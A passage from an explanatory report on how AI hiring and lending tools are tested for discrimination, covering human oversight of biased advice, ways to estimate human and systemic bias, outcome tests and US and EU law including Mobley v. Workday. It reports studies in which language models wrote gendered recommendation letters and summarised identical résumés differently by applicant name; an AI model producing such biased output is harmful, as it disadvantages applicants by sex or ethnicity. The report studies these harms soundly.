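Participants could still be swayed by advice they considered poor. When the advice severely favoured non-white candidates for high-status jobs, participants who later called it poor were still about 45 points less likely to choose mostly white candidates. Participants who took an implicit association test before screening anyone made choices that fitted racial stereotypes less well, by about 13 points. The test uses reaction times to measure how closely people link race with status. However, the significant effect was on how choices differed between high- and low-status jobs, so it doesn't show that the test made people less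 likely to follow biased advice.

### Professionals and a real recruitment agency

Professionals followed advice much less closely in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals saw pairs of these people, chose which person in each pair to hire or lend to, and earned more if the people they chose had done well.

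The professionals worked alone, with a discriminatory model that used gender and nationality, or with a "fair" model that ignored both. The discriminatory model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these users followed it as much as others followed the fair model. Professionals working alone favoured women, those with the fair model favoured neither gender, and those with the discriminatory model favoured men. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

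When a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Unlike Wilson and colleagues' candidates, these applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, so the professionals had other reasons to choose between them. The two experiments also differed in participants, payments and the form of the advice, so they don't show how often reviewers in general copy a model. In both, though, biased advice shifted decisions toward the people it favored.

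In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a model listed 100 candidates, and the recruiter could check the list or skip it and search the database. The search results hid names, photographs and gender. They divided the selection rate for women by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates.

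| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the model's list, with no human choice | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the list, in total | 0.854 |
| – from the list itself | 0.791 |
| – from their own search afterwards | 0.876 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and the model together produced the fairest lists. But recruiters chose which lists to check, partly based on the industry and difficulty of the job. The model's own lists were also more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters checked them. Their ratio was 0.710, compared with 0.699 for all vacancies, which implies about 0.68 where recruiters skipped the list. The mix of jobs could therefore explain much of the difference between 0.813 and 0.854. Jobindex could avoid this problem by choosing at random which vacancies come with a list.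 The ratios compare all the women and men in the database, not equally qualified candidates, so a ratio below 1 doesn't by itself show discrimination.

### Comparing people with models

An employer deciding whether to replace recruiters with a model may want to know which is more biased. A fair comparison gives both the same cases, with the same cues and information, and asks for the same decision at the same stage of hiring. Both should also approve about the same share of applicants, because the size of a gap between groups depends on how selective the decision-maker is.

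The same penalty against a group produces different gaps in approval rates depending on how many applicants are approved. Suppose applicants' quality follows a bell curve and a decision-maker marks down one group by a tenth of a standard deviation. The gap is 4.0 percentage points if the decision-maker approves 50 percent of the other group, 3.0 points at 24 percent and 1.7 points at 91 percent. The racial gap was about 2.1 points both for GPT-3.5-turbo and for the 108 large employers, but the model approved about 91 percent of applicants and the employers contacted about 24 percent. Under the bell-curve assumption, the model's penalty was about 0.13 standard deviations and the employers' about 0.07, so the equal gaps don't show equal bias. The penalties don't settle which was more biased, because the two tasks also differed in other ways.

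Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, came closer to a like-for-like comparison because the people and the algorithms made the same decision about the same cases. They estimated the gender bias of people who evaluated loans on an online lending platform, then trained algorithms on the platform's data. The algorithms reduced both the bias from evaluators' preferences and the bias from their beliefs. However, the estimate of human bias depends on the researchers' economic model of how evaluators decide.

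### Using a model to estimate human bias

When a tester has only records of past decisions, comparing groups' approval rates can mislead. *Using machine bias to measure human bias* (Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2024) instead measures the gap between groups in true positive rate, the share of qualified people whom the decision-maker approves. This normally requires knowing whether each person was qualified, but the paper's method needs that information only for a small, separate set of cases judged by experts, such as a panel of senior recruiters with plenty of time.

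The method has four steps:

1. Train a model on each person's past decisions, so that it imitates that person, bias included.
2. Adjust the model's approval thresholds so that, in both groups, its approvals are the same multiple *c* of the person's actual approvals. This is meant to remove bias that training added.
3. Run the model on the cases the experts judged.
4. Calculate the gap in the model's true positive rates and divide it by *c*.

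Suppose the model makes 90 approvals for every 100 the person made, so *c* is 0.9. If the model approves 63 percent of qualified women and 81 percent of qualified men, its gap is 18 points, and the person's estimated gap is 18/0.9, or 20 points.

The proof that this works assumes that the past cases and the expert-judged cases come from the same population, and that the model has the right mathematical form to describe the person's decisions. The second assumption fails if the person used relevant information that the records leave out, such as how an applicant spoke in an interview. The method treats the experts' judgments as the standard, so it can't detect a bias they share.

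Dong and colleagues tested the method on public data about income, credit, promotion and hospital readmission, but simulated both the correct answers and the decisions. Their ten simulated decision-makers approved about 95 percent of qualified men and between 50 and 90 percent of qualified women. The researchers deliberately used the wrong kind of model to see whether the method still worked. The average error was 5 to 13 percentage points with 100 expert-judged cases per group and 3 to 9 points with 400, depending on the data and the type of bias.

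Comparing approval rates gave errors of 12 to 25 points, but part of that error was automatic. If a fifth of each group is qualified, a 20-point gap among qualified people changes the gap in overall approval rates by only about 4 points. Comparing approval rates could therefore rank the decision-makers correctly and still have a large error on this measure.

The method could help an organisation identify its most biased decision-makers, or compare decisions before and after introducing AI advice. It is too imprecise to detect a gap of two or three points, and simulations alone do not justify disciplining a manager.

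### What oversight has to achieve

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this duty covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy. The paper also notes that it is hard to prove that a system unduly swayed an overseer. A randomised test can show whether a particular arrangement of people and software tends to let bias through, though it can't prove undue influence in a single decision.

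Before an employer counts human review as a safeguard against bias, it should show that reviewers narrow the gap in error rates between groups. Evidence that they often overrule the model isn't enough. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified white applicants and 20 percent of qualified Black applicants. If reviewers reverse 60 percent of the errors for white applicants and 30 percent of those for Black applicants, the error rates fall to 4 and 14 percent. The reviewers have corrected many mistakes, but the gap is still 10 points. The employer should report, for each group, how often reviewers reverse wrong recommendations and how often they reverse correct ones.

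Reviewers can't see the bias by reading one rejection at a time. The employer has to give them results from paired tests, or assign someone else to monitor the pattern of rejections, with the authority to stop using the model. The employer can check whether this works by mixing fictitious applications with deliberately biased advice into the ordinary workload, as the Houston laboratory does with its disguised cases.

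One successful check doesn't show that oversight will keep working. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits. Reviewers could also change how they respond to a hiring model, so the employer should repeat the test after some months of use.

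## Biases these tests cannot see

Suppose a company's software rejects any applicant whose résumé shows more than six months out of work in the past five years. A tester sends it pairs of résumés with the same work history, one under a woman's name and the other under a man's. The software accepts both résumés in a pair or rejects both, so the gap in acceptance rates between women and men is zero, however many pairs the tester sends.

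Suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, all able to do the job. Thirty percent of the women and 10 percent of the men have taken a long break, mostly to look after children or relatives. The software accepts 700 women and 900 men for interviews. The paired test correctly showed that the software ignores names, but the rule about breaks still denies interviews to three times as many women as men.

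The tester could vary the break instead of the name and would find that a break gets an applicant rejected, but this wouldn't show which group loses more, because that depends on how many real women and men have taken breaks. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes most paired tests as tests of "blindness", meaning whether the decision-maker directly uses a characteristic such as race or sex. Testers also keep features that correlate with race, such as neighbourhood, the same across applicants, so their results probably understate how much irrelevant features affect real applicants.

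### Direct and systemic discrimination

Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, set out a way to measure some of what a paired test leaves out. In their terms, direct discrimination means treating two people differently because of their group when everything else the decision-maker can see is the same. Systemic discrimination is the disadvantage in one decision that results from direct discrimination in other decisions. Total discrimination is the difference in average outcomes between members of two groups who started out equally qualified, and it is the sum of the other two:

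total = direct + systemic

An earlier version of the paper (2022) illustrates this with *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a Supreme Court case. Duke Power required a high school diploma for transfers within the company. Black and white employees with the same schooling had the same right to transfer, so there was no direct discrimination. But fewer Black employees had diplomas, partly because of discrimination in schools, and the diploma had no bearing on whether someone could do the work. The Court ruled against the company.

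The researcher has to decide what "started out equally qualified" means. If the starting point is the day someone leaves school, the measure includes discrimination by later employers but not by teachers. Career breaks are a harder case, because some people choose them and others take them after an employer refuses flexible hours. Bohren and colleagues let the researcher decide whether to include such choices in the measure. American disparate impact law doesn't require this decision, because a rule can be unlawful whatever caused the difference between the groups.

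To measure systemic discrimination in hiring, Bohren and colleagues sent fictitious applications to the car companies that had shown the largest racial gaps in the experiment with 108 large employers. Some applicants had no work experience and others had held one similar job. The table shows how many received a callback.

| Experience | White-sounding name | Black-sounding name | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
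| None | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 |
| One similar job | 31% | 27% | 4 |

A tester who used only experienced applicants would report a gap of 4 points. But employers' treatment of beginners also affects who gets experience. To estimate this effect, the researchers counted local job openings (the median was eight) and asked 107 hiring managers in the industry how often a callback leads to an offer. The managers' answers averaged 55 percent for applicants without experience and 71 percent for those with it.

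A simplified calculation shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose everyone applies for eight jobs as a beginner and later for eight more, and each application succeeds or fails independently. The chance of at least one offer is

1 − (1 − callback rate × offer rate)⁸

In the first round, 70 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants get an offer, so white applicants reach the second round with more experience on average. In the second round, 82 percent of white applicants and 62 percent of Black applicants get an offer, a total gap of 20 points. If Black applicants had as much experience as white applicants but employers treated them no better than before, 71 percent would get an offer. On this calculation, direct discrimination accounts for 11 points (82 − 71) and systemic discrimination for 9 (71 − 62). This agrees with the paper's finding that a test of direct discrimination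 would miss nearly half of the total.

That share depends on the order of the calculation. If employers treated Black applicants like white ones but Black applicants' experience stayed the same, 78 percent of Black applicants would get an offer. Systemic discrimination would then account for only 4 of the 20 points. The two answers differ because experience raised callbacks by about 14 points for Black applicants and 5 points for white ones, though that difference is uncertain. Bohren and colleagues acknowledge that the order can matter and show that researchers can average the two versions. The total is 20 points either way, but it relies on hiring managers' estimates instead of actual job offers.

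Systemic discrimination also depends on the number of openings. It is largest when there are a moderate number, because hardly anyone of either race gains experience when openings are very scarce, and nearly everyone does when they are very plentiful. Bohren and colleagues suggest concentrating on discrimination against beginners in these intermediate cases.

Their second experiment shows more directly how a paired test can miss bias. They gave a language model identical résumés under men's and women's names and had it write recommendation letters for jobs in science and technology. In one letter, Matthew "independently spearheaded" projects, and in another, Emily "reliably developed and maintained" software. Then 296 hiring managers each rated four candidates. Women with letters written for men did about as well as the men, but those with letters written for women scored 0.29 standard deviations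 lower than the men on likelihood of being hired, and managers expected to pay them less.

A standard correspondence test would have given both candidates the same letter and found no clear bias. A language model wrote the letters, so the experiment doesn't measure the damage done by letters that people write, although earlier studies found similar differences in human-written letters.

### Stages and cases outside the test

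Discrimination can begin before anyone applies. If an advertising system shows a warehouse job mainly to men, few women will hear of it, even if the employer treats every application fairly. Testers who apply for the job cannot detect this bias because they have already found the advert. Measuring it requires data on who saw the advert.

Discrimination can also continue after the first reply. *Evidence from Field Experiments in Hiring Shows Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination* (Quillian, Lee and Oliver, 2020) combined 12 experiments that followed applicants as far as a job offer, with more than 13,000 applications. Majority applicants received 53 percent more callbacks than comparable minority applicants, but 145 percent more job offers. Among applicants who got a callback, majority applicants were therefore about 60 percent more likely to get an offer (2.45 / 1.53 ≈ 1.6).

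The extra discrimination after the callback was only weakly correlated (0.21) with discrimination before it, so a small callback gap is weak evidence that interviews are fair. However, measuring discrimination through to the job offer usually requires in-person testers, and some of the additional gap may come from imperfect matching between them.

A test that records only whether people get an offer misses differences in the terms. In the study of car dealers described in *Testing discrimination in practice*, dealers were willing to sell to everyone, but their final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than those to white men. Similarly, a hiring test that stops before anyone discusses pay can't detect differences in the salaries offered.

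Unusual cases are easy to miss because testers mostly write typical ones. Suppose software misreads a foreign qualification that one applicant in 500 has, and most people who have it belong to the same ethnic group. A set of invented résumés might not include the qualification at all, and even 1,000 real ones would include it only about twice.

Long conversations pose a different problem because there are too many possible ones to test. Zollo and colleagues found that two chatbots swapped ranks between single questions and longer conversations. To create the longer conversations, they put one, three or five unrelated exchanges about school maths or health before a question hostile to gay people. In ordinary use, someone might reveal her age, religion and family circumstances over several weeks while asking for career advice, and a model's treatment of her could shift along the way.

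Users can also change a system after the developer has tested it. Zollo and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, for pictures of white, Black, Asian and Latina women at different values of the guidance scale, a setting that users can adjust. At 3, a program that detects sexualised images gave all four groups similar scores. From about 7 upwards, the scores for Latina women were far higher than the others, which had barely changed. A developer who tested only the lowest setting would have missed the problem.

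### Text that feeds into someone else's decision

Much of what generative AI produces isn't a decision. Discrimination law compares outcomes such as interviews and loans, but a model may only summarise a file for the person who decides. Zollo and colleagues argue that in such cases developers tend to test whatever is easy to score, which may be unrelated to the harm.

In one simulation of résumé screening, the standard score for summaries differed by no more than 0.02 between racial groups for any of the five models, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the score can miss unequal treatment. Qwen-2 summarized the same résumé under the names John Harris and Diego Hernandez. Harris's summary was 1,009 characters long and called him compassionate, while Hernandez's was 733 characters long and omitted that word. Hernandez's summary scored better (0.42, against 0.33), but the language model playing the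 hiring manager interviewed only Harris.

One pair could be a coincidence, but length, tone and mentions of relevant qualities were also a better guide than the score across the five models. Five models are too few to establish which of these features matter, and a tester would have to choose different features for another job.

The freedom to choose a test creates another risk, which Zollo and colleagues call discrimination hacking, or d-hacking. A company tries several reasonable tests, perhaps with no intention to deceive, and reports one that its system passes. The reported result can be accurate and still be weak evidence of how the system behaves in use.

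### Comparing selection rates

An employer can look for some of these hidden disadvantages in its own records. The simplest measure is the ratio of the groups' selection rates, which can reveal the effect of a rule that name swaps cannot detect. In the example of career breaks, the ratio is 70/90, or 0.78, which is below the federal warning level of 0.8.

However, the employer needs to know how many people in each group applied, and some applicants won't state their race or disability. An outside tester usually can't get this information. Small groups also make the ratio unreliable, as in the test with about 80 Hispanic applicants for teaching jobs.

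The ratio also mixes bias with differences in qualifications. Suppose 60 percent of female applicants and 50 percent of male applicants are qualified. An employer accepts every qualified man but rejects one in six qualified women, and accepts nobody else. The employer therefore accepts half of each group, and the ratio is exactly 1 despite the bias. If the employer instead accepted every qualified applicant, the ratio of the men's rate to the women's would be 50/60, or 0.83, which would look more biased.

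Comparing only applicants with similar qualifications can help, but the researcher has to decide what counts as a qualification. If the researcher compares women and men with equally long career breaks, the results won't show the harm done by a rule against career breaks. Bohren and colleagues connect this to what economists call a bad control, a characteristic that discrimination may have affected. Leaving out every such characteristic doesn't solve the problem, because some affect how well people do the job.

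*Testing discrimination in practice* suggests an experiment that avoids some of these problems. An organisation hides applicants' identities from randomly chosen reviewers, then compares each applicant group's acceptance rates with and without names. The applicants are real, so nobody has to invent realistic cases. But hiding names wouldn't remove a career break from a résumé, so this experiment also wouldn't detect the rule against breaks.

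### Comparing success rates

An outcome test measures what happens to people after they are accepted. If a bank holds one group to a higher standard, the members of that group who get loans should be unusually good at repaying them. A higher repayment rate in one group would therefore suggest bias against it. The idea is usually credited to the economist Gary Becker, and its advantage is that testers don't need to know how qualified each applicant was.

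The test is flawed because it compares averages, while the bank's standard sets the weakest applicant it will accept. Suppose the bank lends to everyone with at least an 80 percent chance of repaying, and 100 people apply from each of two groups.

| Chance of repaying | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 20 |
| 85% | 20 | 60 |
| 60% | 20 | 20 |

The bank makes 80 loans in each group. In group A, the expected number repaid is 60 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.85 = 74, or 92.5 percent. In group B, it is 20 × 0.95 + 60 × 0.85 = 70, or 87.5 percent. An outcome test would suggest that the bank held group A to a higher standard, even though it applied the same one to everyone. The repayment rates differ because more of group A's borrowers are far above the standard.

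The test can also miss real bias. Suppose the bank now turns down 40 of the 60 people in group B who have an 85 percent chance of repaying, while still accepting everyone in group A with the same chance. It makes 40 loans in group B, and 36 of those borrowers, or 90 percent, repay. That is below group A's 92.5 percent, so the outcome test still suggests bias against group A.

Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. As with Heckman and Siegelman's argument about correspondence tests, the result depends on how applicants are spread around the standard. The direct remedy is to compare acceptance rates for people with the same chance of repaying. In the biased case, those rates are 100 percent for group A and 33 percent for group B. But nobody observes a person's chance of repaying, and a credit score may predict repayment less accurately for one group. In hiring, even the measure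 of success may be biased, because supervisors' ratings can reflect the same prejudice as the original decision.

### Which evidence the law asks for

The choice between these measures depends partly on the legal question. A paired test fits a claim of disparate treatment, whereas a claim of disparate impact begins with a rule's effect on real groups. University of Miami Law Review's *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* sets out the steps of a disparate impact case in the United States. The applicant identifies a neutral practice that has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by pointing to another practice that would meet the employer's needs without the same effect, but that the employer refused to adopt.

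New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, relies on selection rates. An independent auditor has to calculate the impact ratios that employers publish, by sex and by race or ethnicity. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. A tool could look fair on this measure but seldom put women in the top 5 percent, who may be the only people the employer interviews. The law also sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require ratios for age or disability. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that penalties can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, but that a state audit in December 2025 found problems with the city's enforcement.

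Age and disability are central to *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California against a company whose software helps employers screen applicants. Derek Mobley and other applicants claim that the software has a disparate impact. Workday doesn't employ the people it screens, but the court accepted that it could be liable as the employers' agent, because the employers had plausibly delegated to it some of the rejecting and advancing of candidates. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains this reasoning.

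In 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Workday had argued that two federal appeals courts held the opposite, according to HR Dive. In July she refused to let the company appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

In her ruling of June 22, 2026, the judge allowed a claim much like the career-break example to go ahead, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. One applicant alleges that hiring software can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave or work patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, and reject people because of them. GPA's *[US] Judge denies Workday's application to dismiss hiring bias allegations* mentions employment gaps as one such sign. The judge also let claims under California's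 discrimination law proceed, even for applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the software from California. She dismissed one applicant's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the applicant had added it without permission.

None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court not to let the applicants sue as a class, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people with age claims. Mills reports that a hearing is due on March 9, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's argument that the three features at issue came from two developers and that each customer switches them on and configures them separately. If that is right, the results of a paired test on one employer's settings may not apply to another's, and a selection ratio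 that pooled all of Workday's customers could hide opposite biases.

Applicants may have to bring such cases themselves. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley with a brief but had not itself sued over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Executive Order 14281 (2025) also directed federal agencies to give disparate impact low priority.

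The EU's AI Act regulates the process more than the result. It classes recruitment systems as high-risk, so they must pass a conformity assessment before going on the market. The developer normally carries out this assessment itself, checking that the system meets the Act's requirements. Developers must also examine their data for possible bias, and employers must monitor the system in use. The Act doesn't set a maximum gap or a minimum selection ratio, so developers have considerable freedom to choose their own tests. Zollo and colleagues think this kind of vagueness allows d-hacking, but they blame it partly on researchers, who haven't yet produced tests reliable enough for regulators to require.

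The Act's duties on hiring systems were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, so employers need to check which date applies. The EU's equality directives already prohibit indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, whether a person or a program makes the decision.
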